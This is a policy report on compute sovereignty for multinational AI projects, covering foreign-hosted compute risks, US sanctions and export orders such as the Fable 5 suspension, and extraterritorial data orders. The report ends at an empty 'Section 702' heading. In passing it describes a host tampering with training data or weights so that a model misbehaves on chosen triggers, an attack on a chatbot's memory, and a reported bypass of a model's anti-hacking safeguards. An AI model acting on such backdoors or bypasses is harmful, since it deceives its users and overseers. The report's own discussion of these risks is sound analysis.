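# Compute sovereignty in multinational AI projects: what is at risk when the computers stand abroad or belong to foreigners

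## What a shared AI project needs from its computers, and who controls them

Compute sovereignty is the control that a state, or a group of states, has over the computing power, or "compute", behind its artificial intelligence. This power comes from specialised chips, thousands of them in each data centre, which train AI models and then run them for users. Few states have enough of these chips to train an advanced model alone, and some researchers have proposed that several states do it together. The member states of such a project would have to decide where the computers stand, who owns them, and whether to buy or rent. Computers located in an outside state, or controlled by a foreign company, might let outsiders copy the work, tamper with it or shut it down. Whether they would depends on details that people often conflate when they discuss "foreign compute", starting with what the computers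 are used for.

### What a training run uses

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In each training step, the chips run the model on a batch of text to predict how each passage continues. The training program then measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. After a great many steps, the weights contain whatever the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model.

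A South Korean project gives a sense of the quantities. A consortium under the telecoms company SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion weights on about ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the main part of the training took about 73 days. It ran on 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips at first and 1,536 later. The leading American firms use far more. At two bytes apiece, the Korean weights would fill about one terabyte, so ten weeks of work by a hall full of machines fits on a drive the size of a wallet. (Nobody needs to steal this particular model, since the consortium published the weights.)

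Each chip handles a slice of the model or a slice of the batch, and the chips have to exchange results before any of them can go on to the next step, so one slow connection leaves the other chips idle. Builders therefore put the chips close together, join them with a purpose-built network, and supply enough steady power to run the whole hall for months. The run also needs its training data and its code. The code includes the recipe, which is the order of the data, the settings, and the many small choices that the developers found by trial and error.

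Hardware fails often at this scale, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can restart. A thief who copies a late checkpoint has most of the finished model. But checkpoints also protect a project whose computers are abroad. If the project keeps its own copies at home and the host turns the machines off, it loses only the work since the last save, provided it can find other machines to continue on.

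Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, differs from training because each copy of the model fits on a small group of machines and answers users independently of the other copies. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies of it. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, while the cost of printing grows with the readership, and each country can print its own copies. States might therefore share the training and each run the model at home. Engineers can also link data centres in several countries for a single training run, but the distance slows it down.

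### Who holds what

When a model "trains on foreign computers", five separate things may be foreign. The first is the site, which determines whose police, courts and air defences are in charge. The second is the building, with its power connection, cooling and doors. The third is the chips, whose owner may not own the building. The fourth is the daily operation, because the operator's staff hold the administrator passwords and can physically reach the machines. The fifth is the origin of the chips, meaning the companies that designed and made them and the governments that can forbid their sale.

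A computer's location, ownership, operation and chip supply can be in different hands, even in projects that governments call sovereign. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which CNAS lists at $3.54 billion, is located in the emirate and owned by a government department. The American company Oracle provides and operates the cloud on infrastructure from the local firm G42, and the more than 4,000 chips are Nvidia's. Adastra2, a much smaller French machine in Montpellier, is owned by a French public agency and housed and run by a French public computing centre, but the American companies AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supply the chips and the surrounding system. If the US government wanted to stop the Abu Dhabi machine, it could try giving an order to Oracle. No American company operates Adastra2, so the US would have to apply pressure more slowly, through spare parts, software updates and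 the next purchase.

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over what is on its soil, and nationality jurisdiction is its authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, apply a similar distinction to the whole AI industry and find that companies' home countries often differ from the countries where operations are located. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they record in the supply chain, while operations on Swiss soil account for one. For Vietnam, the numbers are one by headquarters and four by location. They add that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control. Likewise, a government's legal power over a data centre endangers a project only if the government is willing and able to use it.

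How much of its computing infrastructure a project owns depends largely on its contract. In cloud rental, the project pays to use computers that another company owns and operates. In colocation, it rents space for its own chips in someone else's building, and the landlord supplies power, cooling and guards. Under full ownership, it owns both the chips and the building.

| Arrangement | Building | Chips | Daily operation |
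|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Rented space | Landlord | Project | Project, though the landlord controls power and doors |
| Full ownership | Project | Project | Project, or a contractor it picks |

The table leaves out the site and the origin of the chips because no contract changes them. A data centre that the project owns outright is still subject to the law of the host state, the state where it was built, and will hold much the same chips as a rented one. A single factory in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American firms design most of these chips, so American export controls (rules that require a government licence before goods go abroad) can apply to them.

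Renting chips is not in itself a sign of weakness. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, most developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, do not own the chips they train on. But a typical American developer that rents from an American cloud company has the same government as its supplier, while a group of other states renting from that company would not.

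### The Blueprint and its warning about foreign compute

The fullest argument that such a group should exist, and that it should be wary of foreign computers, is a November 2025 memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025). Its 29 signatories include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Oxford, the Paris Peace Forum and several European universities. The memo is about "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing infrastructure of their own, but without the scale to keep up frontier development independently. It does not list them. Its examples of computing infrastructure are mostly European, but one chart groups the G7 without the United States, and some signatories come from Korea and India, so the term presumably covers countries outside the EU.

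Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state that relies on American or Chinese models gives the supplier a hold over it, because the supplier can copy its data, degrade the service or withhold the best capabilities. A state that avoids those models may fall behind economically and militarily. Building a national model would avoid both problems, but it costs too much. They project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of hardware for the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections extend past growth of 2.4 times a year for the runs and 1.9 times for the clusters, and they caution that the method may be unreliable. The other forecasts they cite are mostly higher. A developer also needs more than one run, since every model takes many experiments and failed attempts.

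Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so states that split the bill each get the whole model for part of the price. This is the main argument for pooling, and it seems sound, but the pooled money might still not be enough. The signatories think the capacity that bridge powers have or could soon build, such as the EU's planned AI gigafactories, is likely to suffice for the next few years, and that keeping up after that would probably take significantly more investment.

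They briefly advise the partnership to aim to minimise its use of compute that is located in non-member states or owned by foreign entities. They accept renting cloud compute as a way to start, but object to it as a permanent arrangement because it "reinforces and creates substantial vulnerabilities over time". They do not say whether location or ownership matters more, or what a project should do when it can meet only one of the two conditions, for instance when a foreign company offers to run a data centre in a member state.

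The reasons are three dangers listed in footnote 21. They correspond closely to the three classic aims of computer security, which are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read a system), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (they cannot stop its owner from using it).

The threat to confidentiality in the footnote is that data and algorithms would lack security guarantees on someone else's machines. In a training run, these include the weights, checkpoints and code. The code is important to protect because, as Abecassis and colleagues observe elsewhere, frontier developers protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret and hardly at all by patents. A rival who reads the code can use the methods in it, and the project might never find out.

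The risk to integrity, in the footnote's words, is of foreign providers "injecting vulnerabilities or manipulating model behavior". A host with access to the machines might alter the training data or the weights so that the model misbehaves in circumstances the host chooses. This is probably the hardest of the three dangers to notice, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights the way a programmer reads code. Every member state that adopted the model would also import the flaw.

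The remaining danger is a loss of availability, in which the provider cuts off access if geopolitical competition intensifies. The project would have no doubt that this had happened. The harm would depend on how soon the project could find other chips and whether it had kept its checkpoints elsewhere.

The footnote's evidence is weak. Its links include a newspaper article on the Chinese company Huawei's covert access to telephone networks and a report of an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini chatbot. These show that suppliers and outsiders can get into systems people depend on, but neither concerns a host who spied on or sabotaged a customer's training run. The dangers may well be real, and a memo of this length can only sketch them, but the claim needs better support than the memo provides.

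They concede that their verdict on foreign compute may change if advances in hardware security and verification make it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access to the machines. Such advances would include chips that keep data encrypted even from the operator. If these chips worked, they would address the worry about confidentiality and much of the worry about integrity. They would not protect availability, because the host could still shut the machines down.

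The advice also leaves out the risk that members pose to one another. Abecassis and colleagues want only a few core facilities, because researchers and chips both do better when concentrated, so most members would have none at home. For a Canadian ministry, a data centre in France is on foreign soil even if France is a partner, and French courts and police have the same physical reach over it as those of any host country. The Blueprint distinguishes between members and non-members, which amounts to assuming that partners will not do to one another what outsiders might. A treaty could make that assumption safer but would not guarantee that it holds.

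### Where the world's AI compute is

How hard the advice is to follow depends on how much compute there is outside the United States and China. According to the Blueprint's figures from October 2025, the United States has about 75% of the world's compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. Its chart shows 1,079,000 "H100 equivalents" for the United States (one equals a single Nvidia H100, a standard chip of the time), 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7.

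The absolute numbers are far too low because they come from Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a now-retired database that covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. The percentages are more trustworthy than the counts because Epoch believed the distribution was broadly representative.

In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of all AI compute delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's share, including the chips it makes itself, at about 10%. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, including the Gulf states and the bridge powers. The 72% is not comparable with the earlier 75%, which describes a sample of known clusters rather than shipments. If anything, the concentration is growing. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, also cites Epoch's release and gives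 the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 as 78%, though the article deserves some caution because it wrongly makes Epoch part of the University of Washington.

These percentages all measure where the chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) points out that location does not show who uses the chips, because customers can rent many of the systems from anywhere. It does not show who owns them either. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch calls them hyperscalers, the usual word for the very largest cloud companies. Some of their compute is abroad, where it counts towards another country's share.

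ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers looked at nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe and found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips in 33 countries. Of these, 27 were in the EU and 26 in the United States. These similar counts do not establish parity, because the census did not measure the clusters' size and a cluster in the EU may well belong to an American company. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had clusters on their own territory that belonged to a domestically owned provider. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers, which they did not count, may add some capacity.

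A group of states that followed the Blueprint's advice literally would therefore find little to rent and would have to build, and it would still depend on foreign suppliers. Nvidia provides the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves the dependence from one layer of American technology to another. This is true, but depending on a chip supplier is less dangerous, because a company that has already sold its chips has much less power over a training run than one whose staff are logged in to the computers running it.

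Before a project spends billions to bring its computers home, it needs to know which risks come from their location, which from their ownership, and which from neither. If the main risk is that a host state can seize or switch off computers on its soil, location matters most, and a foreign-owned data centre in a member state may be tolerable. If governments mostly act through their own companies, a data centre at home gives little protection as long as a foreign firm runs it. A flaw in the chips or a hacker coming in over the internet would threaten computers that the members own and keep at home just as much as rented ones abroad.

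## Service withdrawn on a government's order: the International Criminal Court and the Fable 5 directive

A government can cut a foreigner off from a computer service by ordering the company that supplies it to stop, provided the company is subject to its laws. In 2025 the United States put sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, and the chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account, though the circumstances are disputed. The United States undisputedly gave such an order in June 2026, when it forbade the American developer Anthropic to let any foreigner use its two newest models without a licence. Neither case involved a customer training a model on rented chips, which American law treats differently from both email and finished models.

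### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court is a treaty court in The Hague that tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded on 6 February 2025 with an executive order sanctioning the Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The US added four judges in June, two deputy prosecutors and two judges in August, and two more judges in December, bringing the total to eleven people, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. The US did not sanction the Court as an institution.

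The sanctions forbid Americans and American companies to provide those eleven with "financial, material, or technological" services. Anyone who does so risks up to twenty years in prison and a fine of a million dollars. The offence is providing the service, so the ban applies whether the servers are in Virginia or Amsterdam.

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. According to a part of the report quoted by the blogger Belshaw, Khan's bank accounts were frozen, the Court's American employees were told they risked arrest if they travelled to the United States, and some non-governmental organisations stopped working with the Court.

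Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told journalists the company had neither terminated nor suspended its services to the Court. This does not contradict the original report, which concerned only Khan's email account. According to Techzine, Microsoft stayed in contact with the Court while "disconnecting" Khan so that everything else kept running. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft suspended the account, which the company said it did in consultation with the Court, and later changed its policy. But Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* cites a Belgian report in which Microsoft argued that the Court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. The Court has not publicly settled the matter and did not answer JusticeInfo's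 questions.

It is well established that the US sanctioned Khan, that he lost his account, and that Microsoft went on serving the Court. Who decided to disconnect him and who did it is still disputed. Perhaps Microsoft warned the Court that it could no longer serve Khan and the two arranged his removal, which would fit most versions of events. Even then, an official in the Netherlands lost his account with an American supplier because of American sanctions, and his employer had at most some say in how it happened.

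Accounts of the wider damage also differ. In May 2025 heise online's *Criminal Court* described the Court as virtually paralysed. Benjamin Thorne, who teaches criminal law at the University of Reading and studies the Court's use of technology, gave JusticeInfo a more moderate account. The prosecutor's office slowed down for the first few months because nobody knew which activities might break the sanctions, and some employees reportedly lost access to whole case files, but investigations continued. Much of the damage was the time and attention staff spent working out what "providing services" meant and planning for Microsoft's departure. Reuters reported that the Court was also making back-up copies of its evidence to prepare for that departure.

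That evidence is a closer parallel to a training run than an email account is. The prosecutor's office stores and analyses it on cloud platforms from two American companies, Relativity in Chicago (under a five-year contract worth $2.5 million) and eVault in Boston. The Court took on this dependence without weighing the risk. Herman von Hebel, who became its registrar in 2013, recalled that a supplier's nationality was not yet discussed when the Court was building its digital systems and the member states were holding its budget flat.

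On 31 October 2025 the Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. OpenDesk replaces the office software, which is the easier part, but not the evidence platforms. Thorne said that the Court was still working with Microsoft and that its progress in leaving was unclear. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Trump was considering sanctions on the whole Court, and the switch would come too late if the US imposed them. Thorne thought such sanctions would bring the Court to a halt, and a source told JusticeInfo that even paying staff and running the building's security depend on digital services.

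### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to a limited group of customers. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received an order covering both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the order.

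Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is-informed letter". Export controls normally work through published lists of goods that need a licence for certain destinations. In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence, even if no list mentions it. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, and they often precede a public rule. The same analysis calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

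The licence requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The requirement also covered foreign persons inside the country, including some of Anthropic's employees, under a doctrine called the deemed export. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Lutnick explicitly invoked the doctrine, so Anthropic needed a licence before its foreign staff could use its models.

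It is less clear why he included every foreigner. The rule he cited is about military intelligence services in a few countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprint from Reuters, reports that officials feared such services in China or Russia would use the models. That does not explain a ban on Canadians. A worldwide ban makes it harder for those services to use middlemen in friendly countries, but Lutnick gave little explanation and did not mention this reason. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against use in hacking. The company replied that the method exposed only minor, already known software flaws and that other companies' models could find them too.

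The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone that evening. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice. An online service may have a customer's billing address but no record of their citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software, which may have foreign users. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so it was safer to cut off all users. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

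Amazon's cloud also sells access to Anthropic's models, but the passages of the letter that Bloomberg quoted impose the duty on Anthropic and give Amazon no instructions. Resellers may still have faced legal risk. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to check whether any provider was still passing requests to the two models through a managed service. Either way, buying access through another American company gave customers no protection against an order to Anthropic.

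The order lasted eighteen days. Anthropic's engineers met officials on 15 June, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, to use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and deal with them before others found them. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests. In his 26 June letter he had reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Washington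 Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

### Which American powers reach rented chips

A project that rents computers from an American cloud company is in a different legal position from a Fable user. Sanctions are the most straightforward power the US government could use against it today. The president would declare a national emergency, as Trump did over the Court, and have the Treasury list the project or its leaders. Renting computers to a listed project would then plainly be a forbidden service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services". If the US listed only the project's director, the supplier would have to decide whether selling to the project amounted to serving the director, and the Court's experience suggests that the answer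 would be unclear.

Export controls are a weaker basis for cutting off a customer in, say, France. The US Commerce Department advised in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity is not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results of calculations, so there is no export in the legal sense. For years this allowed Chinese companies to rent, in third countries, chips they could not lawfully have bought.

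In November 2026 Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, moved against that practice with a rule set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule leaves the old opinions formally in place, but anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a "significant" amount of computing to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a list of more than twenty that includes China.

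"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 or H200 chip scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The South Korean training run on 1,024 H200s would have exceeded it, although South Korea is not an embargoed country. Commerce adds up chips across data centres that work as one, so splitting them between linked sites does not avoid the threshold.

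The likely founders of a shared project, such as Canada, France or South Korea, can still rent under this rule. If they owned the machines instead, they would not depend on an American provider, but the rule could still restrict them because it also applies when a data centre changes its use. Suppose that a group of European states bought American chips, ran them at home and later gave a Chinese company a large share of the computing time. The owner or operator would then need an American licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this duty does not depend on having taken part in the original sale, so it would apply even if the chips had been bought second-hand.

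Commerce might also send a cloud company an is-informed letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. That letter rested on the view that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet "releases" the technology to that person. If this were right, letting a foreigner use a chip over the internet might also be a release. Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce would defend its view by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The argument seems weaker for chips, because someone who rents a chip learns almost nothing about how to make one. According to the article, the theory is doubtful even for models, since Commerce itself has said that potential access to a technology is not a release. On the other hand, advanced chips have long been on the control lists, while the status of an AI model as a controlled item was new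 and contested. Commerce would presumably build its case on the chip, as it did in November.

The U.S. Congress has considered removing the doubt with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item from another location over a network, including through a cloud service. The secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill names no countries, so the power could be used against allies as well as rivals. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval. The bill's breadth is evidence that existing law falls short, and its Senate sponsors argued that the current export statute does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden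 Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it went to the Senate banking committee. The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists the Senate vote as pending. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, though the large House majority makes a new attempt likely.

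### Foreign staff and American staff

The June letter applied to a company with some foreign staff. In a multinational project, nearly everyone would be a foreign person, and so would the project itself if its members founded it outside the United States. If its cloud supplier received an order in the same terms, the supplier could not serve the project at all, and the whole run would stop, including the work of any American employees.

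Exemptions would also cause difficulties. On 26 June Commerce exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees, which suited American companies with a few engineers from abroad. A project of ten states would have to get every participating institute approved, so the US government would in effect decide which partners could go on working. The June letter also covered "deemed re-exports", in which someone outside the United States passes controlled technology to a national of a third country. If Commerce licensed a Canadian institute but did not extend the exemption to its foreign employees, the institute might have to keep a Brazilian colleague away from the machines. The supplier could have difficulties too, since a data centre may depend on engineers who are not American citizens.

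Sanctions divide a staff the other way. They bind Americans, so the Court's American employees risked arrest on a trip home, while their Dutch colleagues did not. A project that recruited widely would have employees exposed to each kind of order, and some might leave on legal advice before any supplier had cut the project off.

### What notice and remedy a customer would get

An is-informed letter goes privately to the supplier and can take effect at once. Anthropic had a few hours' notice on a Friday evening, and its customers had less. The November rule allowed more time. Commerce issued it without prior notice or comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but gave data centres already serving the affected customers 90 days to obtain a licence. That would have been long enough to finish the South Korean run, whose main part took 73 days.

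After an order, the supplier can apply for a licence or negotiate, while the customer mostly has to wait, though it can sue. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike the order down, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's powers. Such cases are hard to win because the 2018 export statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to argue that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the constitution. They are also slow compared with a training run. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

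In April 2025 Microsoft said it would "vigorously" contest any government order to halt its cloud operations in Europe, and would arrange for business continuity if it lost (Chan 2025, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*). Such a promise is worth having in a contract, but a supplier normally has to obey an order while contesting it, unless a court suspends the order.

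A more dependable remedy is to send each checkpoint home as soon as the training program saves it. The customer has to set this up in advance, because once an order is in force, the supplier may not be allowed to let the customer log in, even to collect its own files. For a model the size of the South Korean one, a full checkpoint with everything needed to resume training might come to seven terabytes, which a ten-gigabit line can carry in under two hours.

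### Whether the US would do it

There are good reasons to think this is unlikely to happen to a friendly customer. American cloud companies earn a great deal abroad and would earn less if foreign customers came to think Washington might switch off their service. Governments that talk to the US about the Court have made this argument, warning that sanctions on the whole institution would hurt American companies too. After the June order, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that investors would ask whether American AI companies were a safe bet (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The administration says it wants the world to adopt American technology, and it repeated this when it announced the November rule. It also backed down over Fable in less than three weeks.

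The commercial argument concerns whether the government gives an order. It has little bearing on whether the supplier obeys, because disobeying can bring twenty years in prison. Suppliers also sometimes give up business voluntarily. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after an internal review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees, "We decide what products and services to offer to our customers."

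The quick reversal in June is less encouraging for a foreign project than for Anthropic. The order had shut down the main product of an American company that investors had recently valued at $965 billion, and within a week members of Congress were questioning the order. A multinational project would be renting chips to build a competitor to such companies, so fewer people in Washington would probably defend it. Anthropic also got its models back after agreeing to work with the US government on how it releases them, a condition that a project founded to be independent of the United States could hardly accept.

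If an order ended as quickly as the one in June, a project with its checkpoints at home would lose a few weeks, a serious delay on a 73-day run but not a disaster. Sanctions can last much longer. Khan was still under sanctions more than ten months after the executive order, when the US added two more judges to the list.

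## Courts that reach servers abroad: the OVHcloud order in Canada

A government with authority over a cloud company can order it to hand over a customer's data, even when the data is stored in another country. European officials mostly worry about American orders, but one of the most aggressive recent cases involved a Canadian order to OVHcloud, a French company that promises its customers "data sovereignty". OVHcloud runs more than 46 data centres on four continents, two of them in Canada.

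### The order to OVHcloud

On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice issued a production order, which obliges a person or company to hand over records it possesses or controls. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) wanted the subscriber and account data, but not the content of messages, behind four IP addresses on OVHcloud servers in France, Britain and Australia. The investigation concerned national security, according to privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critical account by a Canadian lawyer who helps companies deal with police demands.

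The order named the French parent company as well as its subsidiary in Montreal, and the parent could not obey it without breaking French law. A "blocking statute" from 1968, strengthened in 2022, forbids French companies from giving economically sensitive information to foreign authorities except through official channels. heise online's *Canadian Court*, which draws on court documents, puts the penalty at up to six months in prison and €90,000 per violation. The French economy ministry warned in two letters that giving the data directly to the RCMP would be illegal.

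France was willing to help Canada get the data through the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state collects evidence for another. The French justice ministry promised to speed up such a request, and OVHcloud had already preserved the data. But the RCMP insisted on getting the data directly.

On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. She found that the subsidiary had enough control over the data, partly because it had once given police the subscriber details for an IP address hosted in Germany. She also found that her court had jurisdiction over the parent through its "virtual presence" in Canada, because the group had data centres there and its website presented it as one global business. She accepted that the French statute applied but saw no real risk of prosecution, because France rarely enforces it. In her view,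 the treaty was optional and national security outweighed comity, the respect courts normally show to other countries' laws.

The lawyer at privacylawyer.ca disputes nearly all of this. The first objection is that the idea of virtual presence comes from a 2018 British Columbia appeal about the classified-ads site Craigslist, which had told police it would comply with an order, whereas OVHcloud had refused. The second is that a subsidiary does not control its parent's files just because it passes on a request that the parent is happy to answer. The second objection seems stronger, because other Canadian courts have taken the Craigslist ruling further. Alberta's appeal court followed it in a case about Facebook data, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, although Facebook too had cooperated. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*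 covers a similar ruling on data that the company involved could reach only from California.

OVHcloud asked Ontario's Superior Court to review the decision in late October 2025, around the deadline for handing over the data. By 31 July 2026, Canadian authorities had charged both companies with obstructing justice and failing to comply with the order. OVHcloud (2026) said it would contest the charges and mentioned no ruling from the Superior Court. It added that France could still process a treaty request within weeks. If so, the RCMP could have had the data in early 2025.

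### Territory, nationality and business presence

If an American company runs a data centre in Sweden, Sweden can claim jurisdiction over it because of its location and the United States because of the company's nationality, and their orders may conflict. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that territorial jurisdiction can also cover conduct abroad that has substantial effects within the state's territory.

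Canada's claim over the French parent fits neither principle neatly. The servers were abroad and the company was French, so the court relied on the group's business in Canada. A project that rents from a large cloud company therefore has to consider the host state, the company's home government, and any other country where the company has customers, since that country might make a similar claim.

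Such a claim is harder to enforce than to make. Canadian police cannot search a building in Roubaix, where OVHcloud has its headquarters, and French police would probably arrest them if they tried. A production order avoids this problem by requiring the company to retrieve the data itself, but it works only if the company has something to lose in Canada. OVHcloud does, because it has a subsidiary and two data centres there. A French operator with no foreign business could probably ignore the order.

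Operators like that tend to be small. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (michaelgeist.ca, 2025) calls this a catch-22 for Canada. Smaller Canadian companies might stay out of reach of American courts but lack the money to build a serious competitor, while larger ones have so many links to the United States that they are as exposed as American companies. A shared AI project would have the same difficulty finding a supplier, because a training run needs thousands of chips in one place.

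Partners can use these powers on one another too. The law firm Osler points out that Britain has a statute for obtaining data stored overseas, and that the EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets a court in one member state order a cloud company in another to produce evidence, wherever the data is. These powers are for criminal investigations, and most projects will never encounter them, but a treaty between the members would need to settle whether their police may use them on the project's computers.

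### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), the American law that Europeans cite most often, grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Ireland. In 2013 US prosecutors in a drug case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account. Microsoft kept the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force there. The government replied that Microsoft's employees could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the Court ruled, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

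The act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. "Control" is the broadest of the three terms, and in American litigation it can cover data that a company has the legal right or the practical ability to obtain, such as files held by a subsidiary. The act can also apply to a foreign provider that does enough business in the United States to come under the jurisdiction of American courts, as OVHcloud came under the jurisdiction of a Canadian court.

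Under the act, investigators generally need a warrant to obtain the content of files and messages, so they must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For other records, such as who logged in and when, a lesser court order or a subpoena may be enough, as D-Central's *The US CLOUD Act and Canadian AI Data* (2026) explains.

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider that receives an order has fourteen days to challenge it, but only if the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has signed a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign. If the conflict is with the law of a country that has no agreement, the provider can still ask the judge to weigh the two countries' interests under the doctrine of comity. OVHcloud lost that argument in Ontario.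 A court can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about the order, so the customer may never get a chance to contest it.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France. A senator asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said that he could not, but that it had never happened. He also told the senators that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded. People often quote his answer as a confession, but it was just an accurate description of the law, and any American cloud company would have to give the same one. (The EU has since proposed grading cloud services by how independent they are of foreign governments.)

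### Section 702

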